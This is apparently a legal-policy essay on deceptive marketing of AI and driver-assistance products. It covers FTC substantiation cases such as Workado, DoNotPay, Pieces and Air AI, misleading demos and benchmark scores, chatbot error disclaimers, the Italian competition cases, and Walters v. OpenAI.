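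Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading even with "Supervised" attached. In October 2026 Tesla's European websites switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) found that little else on the German page had changed. Tesla still promised that the car would drive its owner "almost anywhere" under supervision, and still ended the page with a section headed "The future is autonomous". A regulator who judged the page by its net impression would have to consider those passages along with the better name.

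Private buyers have had more difficulty than the DMV. In a separate federal lawsuit, California customers accuse Tesla of falsely stating that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tesla's lawyers argued in 2022 that failing to reach a long-term goal is not fraud. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of buyers to sue together. She reasoned that Tesla sells directly to the public and its website is typically the only written source of detailed information, so almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software would have read the description there (quoted in Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

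The Ninth Circuit threw out that order in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that they had all seen the hardware statement, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. A claim about the product's name might avoid part of this problem, since nearly all buyers learn the name of a feature before they buy it, but they could still differ over what they took the name to mean.

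### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, tested product names in 2019 by asking more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) lists them as Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The researchers told respondents the names but not what the systems did, so differences in the answers came largely from the words and what people already associated with them.

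*Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (Insurance Journal, 2019) reports that almost half of the people surveyed thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". For each of the other system names, a third or less thought so. According to Consumer Watchdog, 6% thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

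Tesla objected that the respondents were not representative of its owners, and added that anyone opposed to "Autopilot" should presumably oppose "automobile" too. The first point is fair, since few respondents had driven a car with such a system, and owners learn from experience and from the car's alerts. Tesla was also much more famous than its rivals, so some people may have been reporting what they had heard about Teslas rather than what the word suggested to them. Still, the survey is good evidence of what people may believe when choosing a car, before they own it.

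A survey of German customers that Tesla conducted and published seems to show that the name Autopilot misled few of them. 98% understood from Tesla's communications that the driver must stay in control at all times, and only 7% said the name had made them believe the car was fully autonomous. The order of the questions probably lowered the second figure. Before asking about the name, Tesla quoted its on-screen warning to keep both hands on the wheel and asked whether customers knew of it, so anyone the name had misled had to admit to a mistake that the survey had just corrected. Even if 7% is right, the name gave about one customer in fourteen a dangerous belief about the car.

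In a larger survey, researchers at MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power questioned 4,000 vehicle owners, most of whom thought that driver-assistance technology made a car "fully automated", according to Streetsblog USA (2021). This suggests widespread confusion about automation, but the researchers did not compare names, so the results don't show how much of the confusion the names caused.

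### Demonstrations

US law on product demonstrations goes back to *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that an undisclosed mock-up is deceptive if viewers think they are seeing the proof for themselves, even if the underlying claim is true. In a television commercial for Rapid Shave, a shaving cream, Colgate-Palmolive appeared to shave sandpaper clean moments after applying the cream. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking, and the company had filmed plexiglass sprinkled with sand. It argued that the cream could eventually shave sandpaper. The court did not object to using mashed potato in place of ice cream under hot studio lights, as long as the advertiser does not offer its appearance as proof of the product's qualities.

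To make its December 2023 video *Hands-on with Gemini*, Google gave Gemini, its new AI model, still frames from the footage and typed prompts. For about six minutes, the video shows a person drawing, moving objects and making hand gestures on a table while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud in real time. A note under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the model had received no video or audio.

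Google published some of the real prompts in a blog post for developers. In the video, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and the model recognises the game. In the post, Google shows the model all three hand positions at once, asks what the person is doing and hints that it is a game. Google defended the video by saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that it wanted to inspire developers by showing what they might build.

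This defence resembles Colgate-Palmolive's. Gemini could identify the game, but under easier conditions than the viewer saw. Cutting a pause exaggerates the model's speed, and Google disclosed that edit. Removing the hint and replacing still pictures with apparent live vision are more serious edits because they change the task, so the viewer credits the model with an ability that the test did not show. A caption such as "We gave the model still images and typed hints" would have corrected most of this, but it would have made the video much less impressive.

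### Features that do not exist yet

Apple advertised a feature that it could not yet deliver. In June 2024 the company announced a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, which would draw on a user's messages and calendar. That autumn it promoted the iPhone 16 with a commercial in which the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man she met at a café some months earlier, and Siri answers immediately. Customers who bought the phone could not do this. In March 2025 Apple said the feature would take longer than planned and withdrew the commercial.

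Buyers brought a class action against Apple in a federal court in San Jose the same month. They alleged that they had bought phones, or paid more for them, because of abilities the phones did not have. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Apple change or drop the heading "Available Now" on its web page for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The heading appeared above several features that Apple had not released, including the new Siri. The division considered Apple's footnotes about timing insufficiently clear and too far from the claim.

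Companies may announce planned features that are later delayed, but the commercial went further by showing a person using the feature, which viewers normally take to mean that the phone can do it now. This has the same effect as the present-tense wording that Cox held against Tesla. Apple could have shown the same scene with "Coming next year" in large type. Even then, the promise would have been misleading if Apple had no good reason to expect to keep it, and customers would still have been buying a phone because of a feature they might never get.

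### When "PhD-level" becomes a factual claim

AI companies also make claims about the general intelligence of their products. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert" in any subject.

A company could defend the phrase "PhD-level in anything" as puffery by arguing that nobody measures intelligence in doctorates. A PhD certifies research in one narrow field and nobody has one in every field, so the phrase is an obvious exaggeration. Customers also know that they are buying a chatbot, and many try it for free before they pay.

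A PhD, however, is a real qualification, and AI companies have used it as a yardstick. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had exceeded the accuracy of people with PhDs on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A company that cites such results invites customers to take claims of PhD-level ability literally. Demis Hassabis, the head of its competitor Google DeepMind, also took them literally in September 2025, when he called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense because the chatbots of the time could still fail at school mathematics and simple counting. His examples may be out of date, but they could refute such claims only if the claims had some factual content.

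In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court considered a similar slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." It held that the slogan was puffery on its own but became a misleading statement of fact once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

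By that reasoning, "PhD-level intelligence" alone on a billboard is probably puffery. Next to a chart of test scores, it becomes a claim about those tests, and it may well be true. But a reasonable customer may take it to mean that the product can do the work of someone with a doctorate, which includes noticing when an answer is wrong. High scores on multiple-choice questions do not establish that the product can do this work.

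The phrase is most clearly a factual claim when a company applies it to a particular service. A customer who reads "PhD-level tax help" will expect the service to be at least as accurate as an ordinary accountant. That expectation would be false for Tax Expert's two-state customers, however well the underlying model does in physics.

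## The evidence a performance claim needs

Under US law, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. An advertisement without it is unlawful even if the claim later turns out to be true, so a company that advertises "PhD-level tax help" can break the law before anyone shows that the help is bad.

The FTC explained in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision that an objective claim about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. Customers would rely less on "95% accurate" if they knew the company had guessed the number, so the claim misleads them about the evidence even if the number is correct.

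How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the wording of the claim. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If an advertisement doesn't mention a particular kind of support, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. For Tax Expert, these factors favour proper testing, because a wrong return can bring a customer a penalty and the company can cheaply run its chatbot on old returns that accountants have already checked. Implied claims need evidence too, so if an advertisement shows a fruit picker who worked in several states, the company needs results for returns like his.

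A company cannot make up for missing evidence by producing it after making a claim. If it advertises in February and its first tests, in May, show that the claim was correct, it still broke the law in February. The FTC may consider the later evidence when it decides whether to sue, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be, and it often sees little point in suing over a claim that has proved true.

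In cases about AI products, the FTC typically alleges that a claim was "false or unsubstantiated". It can then win without measuring the product's performance, by showing that the seller never measured it.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company once called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

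The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado alleges that the company neither built nor tested the underlying model. Workado had taken a free model that two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, made for a bachelor's thesis. They had trained it only on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they report an accuracy of 98.2% on that kind of text. Workado's number was thus close to a genuine result, but the company's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday prose.

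The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI texts. Workado also named Claude, Bard and GPT-4 in its advertisements, although the students had trained this model on no AI text except ChatGPT's.

Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that a detector sorts correctly, but the 53.2% covers only AI texts. The FTC confused the two in its press release, which gave 53% as the "accuracy rate". CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* quotes an FTC official who called the product no better than a coin toss. That comparison is unfair, because a coin toss would also flag half of the human texts as AI. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly identified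 2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8% of the human texts and wrongly flagged about 4%. Their scores on research summaries imply a similar rate of about 3%. On everyday prose, then, the detector's main fault was missing nearly half of the AI texts.

### How many flagged essays are false accusations

A teacher who uses a detector wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay really came from AI. No accuracy figure can answer this alone, because the answer also depends on how many students use AI. Let *a* be the share of essays that come from AI, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are false accusations is then

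*f*(1 − *a*) / [*f*(1 − *a*) + *ca*].

If 50 of 1,000 essays come from AI, a detector that correctly classifies 98% of each kind flags 49 AI essays and 19 human ones, so 28% of the accused students are innocent. At its estimated rates for everyday prose (*c* = 53.2%, *f* = 4.2%), Workado's detector flags about 27 AI essays and 40 human ones, so 60% of the accused are innocent. The table shows the results for other rates of AI use.

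| Essays from AI, per 1,000 | False accusations if the detector is right on 98% of each kind | False accusations with the estimates for everyday prose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 of 30 flags (67%) | 42 of 47 flags (89%) |
| 50 | 19 of 68 (28%) | 40 of 67 (60%) |
| 100 | 18 of 116 (16%) | 38 of 91 (42%) |
| 200 | 16 of 212 (8%) | 34 of 140 (24%) |
| 500 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 21 of 287 (7%) |

Even a detector that really was 98% accurate would mostly accuse innocent students in a class where almost nobody used AI. A teacher who reads "98% accurate" as a 98% chance of guilt is right only if half the essays come from AI. If 5% of the essays come from AI, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

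A company that sells to schools should therefore test and state how often its product flags human work as AI-written. Workado instead presented this error as a strength, telling customers that its detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic."

### What Workado must do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires no payment. It forbids the company to make any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats the claim. The order requires evidence of sufficient "timeliness", which is a little looser than CyberScoop's conclusion that Workado must rerun its tests every time it advertises. Still, a test against the chatbots of 2023 would hardly support a claim about those of 2026.

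Workado must also keep records of how it prevented overlap between training and test data, and of why the test data suit the product's expected uses. If the company had tried to explain in writing why research summaries were a suitable test for marketing copy, it would probably have noticed the mismatch. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The second group also wanted the company to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. But Workado can comply with that ban by saying nothing about accuracy, which would leave its customers still not knowing how much to trust a flag.

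### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and contracts that fitted each customer's case. Its website prominently displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that a high-school student had written for the newspaper's youth platform.

The FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay alleges that the company never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check the quality of its documents. Its chatbot asked an assault victim for only a "short phrase" about the incident, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. The company also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which was obviously impossible.

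The FTC finalised its order against DoNotPay in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. It could therefore still make the claim about a better product. One suitable test would give the same cases to the service and to practising lawyers, and have other lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them.

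### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals AI tools for clinical documentation. It advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same limit written two ways. Healthcare Dive reported that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

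Establishing an error rate this low takes a great deal of reviewing. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support "less than one in 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than twelve years for one full-time reviewer. The claimed error rate also means little until the company explains what counts as severe and whether it counts errors per summary or per sentence.

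The 2024 settlement involved no money. Pieces agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will disclose what they mean and how it calculated them. This helps hospitals more than only banning unsupported claims would, because their own specialists can judge the method.

### Air AI and other recent cases

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Claims about agents need broader evidence than claims about single answers, because an agent that mishears an email address can ruin an otherwise perfect sales call. If a job has ten steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it completes the whole job only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

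Air AI, an Arizona company, advertised a telephone agent that could hold conversations of up to 40 minutes and do "the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. It charged $25,000 to $100,000 for a licence to use and resell the agent. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the product often failed to place calls, schedule appointments or take down email addresses, and that customers had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months preparing the agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. The agent read its private instructions aloud, hung up on people and invented answers, so he decided he could not show it to the builder.

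Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The FTC announced a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the defendants could not pay. That left $50,000 for customers, who the agency estimated had lost about $19 million. The settlement also bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities. Much of the case concerned promises of earnings and refunds, so it is a weaker guide than Workado to how thoroughly a company must test an agent.

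DLA Piper (2026) lists Air AI as one of three deceptive AI marketing cases the FTC had filed since April 2025. The FTC said another of the three, against Growth Cave, also involved false claims about "AI software". Everything-PR, a trade site, reports judgments of about $48.6 million in that case, also partly suspended. Another website, Record of Record, describes a $930,000 settlement with Cox Media and two other defendants. They had offered advertisers AI that supposedly chose its targets by listening to conversations near people's devices, a claim the FTC alleged was false.

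### Benchmark scores

AI developers usually back up claims about their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The model has to change the software's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted scores on it when they launched new models.

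In February 2026 OpenAI advised against using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason: some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. Many of the automatic tests were also faulty and rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so a reader cannot tell from the score whether it is too high or too low.

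Suppose a model was trained on 200 of a benchmark's 500 coding tasks, and it solves 95% of those but only 50% of the other 300. It solves 190 + 150 = 340 tasks in total, so its developer can truthfully report 68%. A customer whose code was not in its training data should expect about 50%.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since examined this benchmark for flaws as well. Coding models have improved quickly, so much of the rise may be real, but the pass rate alone does not show how much.

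A score can also mislead when the developer lets the model try each task several times and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task on 40% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98.3%, chance of solving it at least once in eight, if the attempts are independent. That score is a fair measure for a programmer who can run automatic tests to find a version that works, but not for Tax Expert's customers, who would get eight refund figures and no way to tell which was right. If the product itself made eight attempts and chose one, the company should report how often the chosen answer was right.

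Extra computing has a similar effect, because many models do better when they can work on a question for longer. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Both scores were accurate, but a customer on an ordinary subscription would not have got the higher one.

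Finally, the test may differ from the customer's work, as Workado's did. A programming benchmark includes a written task and a way to check the result, but someone who asks for "a booking page for my salon" provides neither and may not notice that the page lets two clients book the same hour.

### The reply that benchmarks are for experts

Developers can reply that benchmark scores are meant for researchers and engineers, who know what the tests leave out. This argument has some legal support, since the FTC judges a message aimed at specialists by how specialists would understand it. It is a good defence of a score in a technical report that explains the number of attempts, the computing power used and the checks for contamination. Developers would publish less if they had to word every table of scores for the general public.

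The defence fails once the score appears in an advertisement, as Workado's case shows. Sivesind and Winje labelled their results "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. An engineer would have understood the limit. Workado copied the number without the label onto a page for marketers and students, where it became a claim about those readers' own writing.

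Experts cannot always detect a misleading score either. They can allow for extra attempts if the developer discloses them, but they can seldom check for contamination, because developers rarely publish their training data. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track its models' abilities, and needed a special investigation to find out how unreliable the benchmark had become. Texas took action over the figures Pieces gave hospitals, even though hospitals are professional buyers.

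Suppose the developer of the model behind Tax Expert reports that the model scored 96% on an accountancy examination. The tax company may repeat the score if it is true and the company makes clear that it comes from an examination. If the company prints "96%" beside "Get your taxes right in minutes", customers will apply the number to their own returns, and the company would need test results from similar returns to support it.

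## Error notices and terms of use

The main chatbot companies print a general caution in small type beside the text box, where customers can see it as they type. A company that has tested its product could print the results there instead. The chatbot companies put longer warnings in their terms of use, the contract that people accept by signing up or by using the product.

In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google and Anthropic used similar wording for Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT's notice had been a little more specific in May 2023, when, according to a court filing by OpenAI, it warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts." A second notice, at login, warned that the system "may occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information."

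Even a warning can overstate a product's reliability. "Occasionally" is a vague claim about frequency, but few readers would take it to mean four answers in ten, which is how often Tax Expert gets two-state returns wrong.

The table compares these notices with three that companies agreed to display in Italy, in English translation.

| Chatbot | Notice | Place | Topics singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
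| ChatGPT, 2023 | May produce inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts" | Always under the text box, with another notice at login | None |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Under the text box | None |
| DeepSeek, Italy | "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" | Always under the text box, and on the sign-up page | Medical, legal and financial answers carry an extra warning |
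| Mistral's Le Chat, Italy | "Le Chat may make errors. Check the responses." | Always under the text box, before and after login | None |
| Nova AI, Italy | "AI responses may not be accurate," with advice to verify them | On the chat screen and the sign-up page | None |

None of the notices gives an error rate or names a task that the model does badly.

The terms of use are blunter. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* quotes OpenAI's terms, under which users agree not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information" or in place of professional advice. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has a similar clause, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. Anthropic warns that Claude's output "may not always be accurate." OpenAI's clause is fairly reasonable because the word "sole" still lets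 users rely on answers they have confirmed elsewhere. But it applies equally to questions about capital cities and drug doses, and users have to open the contract to find it.

### The Italian cases

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has pressed three companies to make their warnings more visible. Between April and June 2025 it opened investigations into the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and Scaleup, a Turkish company whose Nova AI service gives customers access to other companies' chatbots.

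The authority alleged that all three had failed to warn users clearly and immediately that answers might be inaccurate or invented. According to PPC Land (2026), it regards the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even if the user pays nothing, so it can apply consumer law to free chatbots.

DeepSeek had a notice before the case began. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the notice told users that they were dealing with an AI system and that the replies were "for reference only," but DeepSeek had not translated it into Italian. The phrase was a poor warning even in English, because people use reference books to find facts they can rely on.

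On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed the cases without finding any infringement. It accepted the companies' commitments and made them binding. It fined nobody, but a company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to €10 million. The cases therefore do not establish that a chatbot without a permanent notice breaks Italian law, and the commitments bind only these companies.

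DeepSeek had 90 days to add its notices and translate its terms. It also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and having it retrieve information from authoritative sources as it answers. The authority welcomed this attempt to address the cause of the problem. However, as PPC Land points out, DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken these steps, not show that its model makes fewer errors.

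Mistral had one day to put the notice on its website and a week to put it in its app. The notice links to the terms of use. Mistral agreed to add a section to those terms warning that output "may occasionally be imprecise" and is no substitute for legal, tax or medical advice. Mistral also had to link to the terms from its sign-up and login pages and its app-store listings, and to translate its whole website within four months.

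Nova AI had 60 days, and its case concerned more than errors. The authority thought customers might believe that Nova combined the answers of several chatbots, when it only passes on each chatbot's answers. That would give them a false impression of its abilities, since a system that compared several answers could catch some mistakes. Nova agreed to make its role clear. Yet in its new slogan it promises "efficiency of use through aggregation." The company means that it collects several models in one place, but a customer could easily think that it combines their answers, which is the misunderstanding it had agreed to clear up.

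Another regulator may also set requirements for the same screens. Italy's communications authority declined to give an opinion in any of the three cases because it considers these chatbots a kind of search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces. The competition authority replied that chatbots mostly generate answers from what they learned in training, and that the act leaves consumer law in force anyway.

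### What a permanent notice leaves out

A permanent notice in the user's own language is better than an untranslated one. People see it before they sign up, and newcomers learn from it that fluent text may be false. Researchers have run experiments on whether people heed such notices, but even a user who takes one entirely seriously cannot tell from it which answers to check, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

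Suppose customers ask Tax Expert 1,000 questions. Of these, 900 concern simple returns, and the chatbot gets 9 wrong. The other 100 concern income from two states, and it gets 40 wrong. Customers who follow the "always verify" notice must check 1,000 answers to find 49 errors, which would use up much of the time the product was supposed to save. If the company showed a warning only on two-state questions, customers could check 100 answers and find 40 of the 49 errors. They would miss the other nine, so the company should also tell them that about 1% of the unmarked answers are wrong.

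DeepSeek's extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers partly does this. It marks the topics where an error could do the most harm, but it does not separate reliable answers from unreliable ones within those topics. A tax chatbot with the same warning would show it under nearly every answer.

### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, went well beyond warning about mistakes. In the version that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. The terms covered the Copilot apps and websites, and conversations with Copilot inside other apps. They did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, part of the company's office software, unless Microsoft stated in a particular app or service that they did.

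The description was hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which included rules for shopping through Copilot and for "Actions," tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf. Microsoft made users solely responsible for the results of those tasks and required them to cover its losses from claims over their use of Copilot.

Android Authority contrasted the disclaimer with an advertisement in which Microsoft offered Copilot as a way to come up with new business strategies. The comparison may be a little unfair, because a business might well use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has different terms. But Microsoft uses the Copilot name for many products, each with its own terms and warnings, as Notebookcheck complains in *"Don't rely on Copilot," Microsoft says*. Someone who sees an advertisement for "Copilot" cannot easily tell which contract applies.

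Social media users noticed the clause in the spring of 2026 and mocked it. In April a Microsoft spokesperson told *PCMag* that it was "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings as a search companion in Bing. The spokesperson said the wording no longer reflected how people used the product and that Microsoft would change it in the next update.

The phrase is old. In the first version archived in its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, Microsoft described the service as "for entertainment purposes" and told people not to use it for "advice of any kind." It kept both phrases in a later version that also applied to Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com. In October 2025, less than six months before calling the passage a leftover, Microsoft rewrote the terms to make them, in its words, "clearer and simpler." It narrowed "advice of any kind" to "important advice" and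 added the word "only" after "entertainment purposes."

A new version of the Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for the company's consumer products, took effect on 30 September 2026. In its summary of the changes, Microsoft says it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. The agreement also refers users to separate Copilot terms, now on Microsoft's own site instead of Bing's. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, a page that tracks such contracts, quotes a clause against using AI without "appropriate human oversight" for decisions that may affect someone's legal position, finances or job. This is more useful than the word "entertainment" because it identifies the decisions that need human oversight. Another clause limits the damages a customer can recover to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. If a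 wrong answer led to a $2,000 tax penalty, a user of the free version would have to pay at least $1,990 of it wherever that clause is enforceable.

The phrase "for entertainment purposes only" would probably not protect Microsoft from a deception claim over an advertisement that promised dependable advice, since the FTC gives little weight to disclaimers buried in the terms. The phrase is also misleading, because Copilot can summarise a document or draft a letter well enough to be useful, and a cautious person who took the terms literally would give up that help.

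### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Warnings helped OpenAI more in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. Two years earlier, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had supplied. After further requests, it produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, although Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had discovered the error within about 90 minutes and never published the claim.

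Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three independent grounds (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses," and he had seen its warnings repeatedly. He also admitted that he had not believed the output (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

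Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a model that the company knew would produce false statements. Cason replied that such a rule would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice," meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

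The general notice was therefore only part of OpenAI's defence. The think tank AEI notes that Cason also relied on more specific warnings in the conversation itself. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in which the foundation filed its lawsuit. Someone who knows that a model could not open a document has good reason to distrust its summary. However, ChatGPT then supplied a summary anyway, and a less experienced reader might have concluded that it had opened the link after all.

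The law professor Eric Goldman considers the case too weak to settle much. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail.

### Why consumer law asks a different question

A company whose warnings defeat a defamation claim may still have deceived its customers. Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, and the Georgia court asked how a reader in Riehl's position would have understood the statement. The FTC protects customers and considers the net impression on a reasonable customer. Many customers have no experience with ChatGPT, so Riehl's experience would matter little. The FTC also would not have to prove fault or financial loss, which Walters failed to show.

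The two areas of law also consider different statements. Suppose Tax Expert invents a fraud conviction for a local accountant, but the customer who reads it knows him well and doesn't believe it. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, the accountant probably has no claim. But the company may still have deceived the customer if it sold her the chatbot as a reliable guide to choosing an accountant.

A company's defence against a defamation claim may conflict with its bold advertising. In court, the company benefits if reasonable people disbelieve an answer until they have checked it, but its advertisements usually suggest that they can trust the answer. Tedone expects the courtroom argument to become harder to sustain as people trust chatbots more and use them for everyday decisions. She thinks an English claimant would also struggle on the same facts, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious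 harm and the only reader did not believe the accusation.

The notice also doesn't appear when text is copied out of the chatbot. If a user pastes an accusation the chatbot invented into an email, the recipients don't see the warning about mistakes. The person accused may never have used the chatbot or accepted its terms.

A German court was stricter. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok had wrongly claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim as xAI's own. Differences between the two cases lessen the conflict with *Walters*. Anyone on X could read Grok's claim, whereas ChatGPT made its accusation to one sceptical journalist. Campact also sought to stop xAI from repeating the claim and did not seek damages, so it did not have to prove fault or financial loss. In the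 United States, Meta settled the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim over its chatbot in August 2025, before a court had ruled on the legal effect of Meta's warnings.

### When a notice informs

Imagining that every user obeyed a notice helps show whether it is meant to inform them. If everyone had treated Copilot as entertainment only, nobody would have used it to plan a business, and Microsoft would have lost customers it had advertised for. The clause made sense only as a way to assign blame after something had gone wrong. By contrast, Tax Expert's company could accept every customer obeying "We get 4 in 10 two-state returns wrong. See an accountant." Tax Expert would receive a tenth fewer questions and avoid most of its errors.

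The notice "Check important info" is harder to classify. A user who has a good source can follow this advice and will sometimes catch an error. But she has to guess which answers need checking, and often she asked the chatbot because she had no other way to find out. The notice would help her more if, for example, an answer about a tax rule came with a link to the tax authority's page on it.

Companies cannot list every weakness of a general chatbot, but they could disclose the ones they have measured and show each warning when a user asks a question it applies to. Like other businesses, they may also use a contract to settle who pays for mistakes, as long as they do not treat the contract as a way to inform customers about the product.

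## What warnings do to users' trust and reliance

A warning changes what a user does only if she notices it, understands it, judges that it applies to her question and acts on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) takes these four steps from earlier research on warnings. A Tax Expert customer with income in two states may never look at the grey warning under the text box. If she does, she may think "mistakes" means typing errors, or assume the warning is about harder questions than hers. Or she may accept that her refund figure could be wrong and file it anyway, because the deadline is tonight and she knows no accountant. If 70% of the users who reach each step pass it, about 24% pass all four (0.7⁴).

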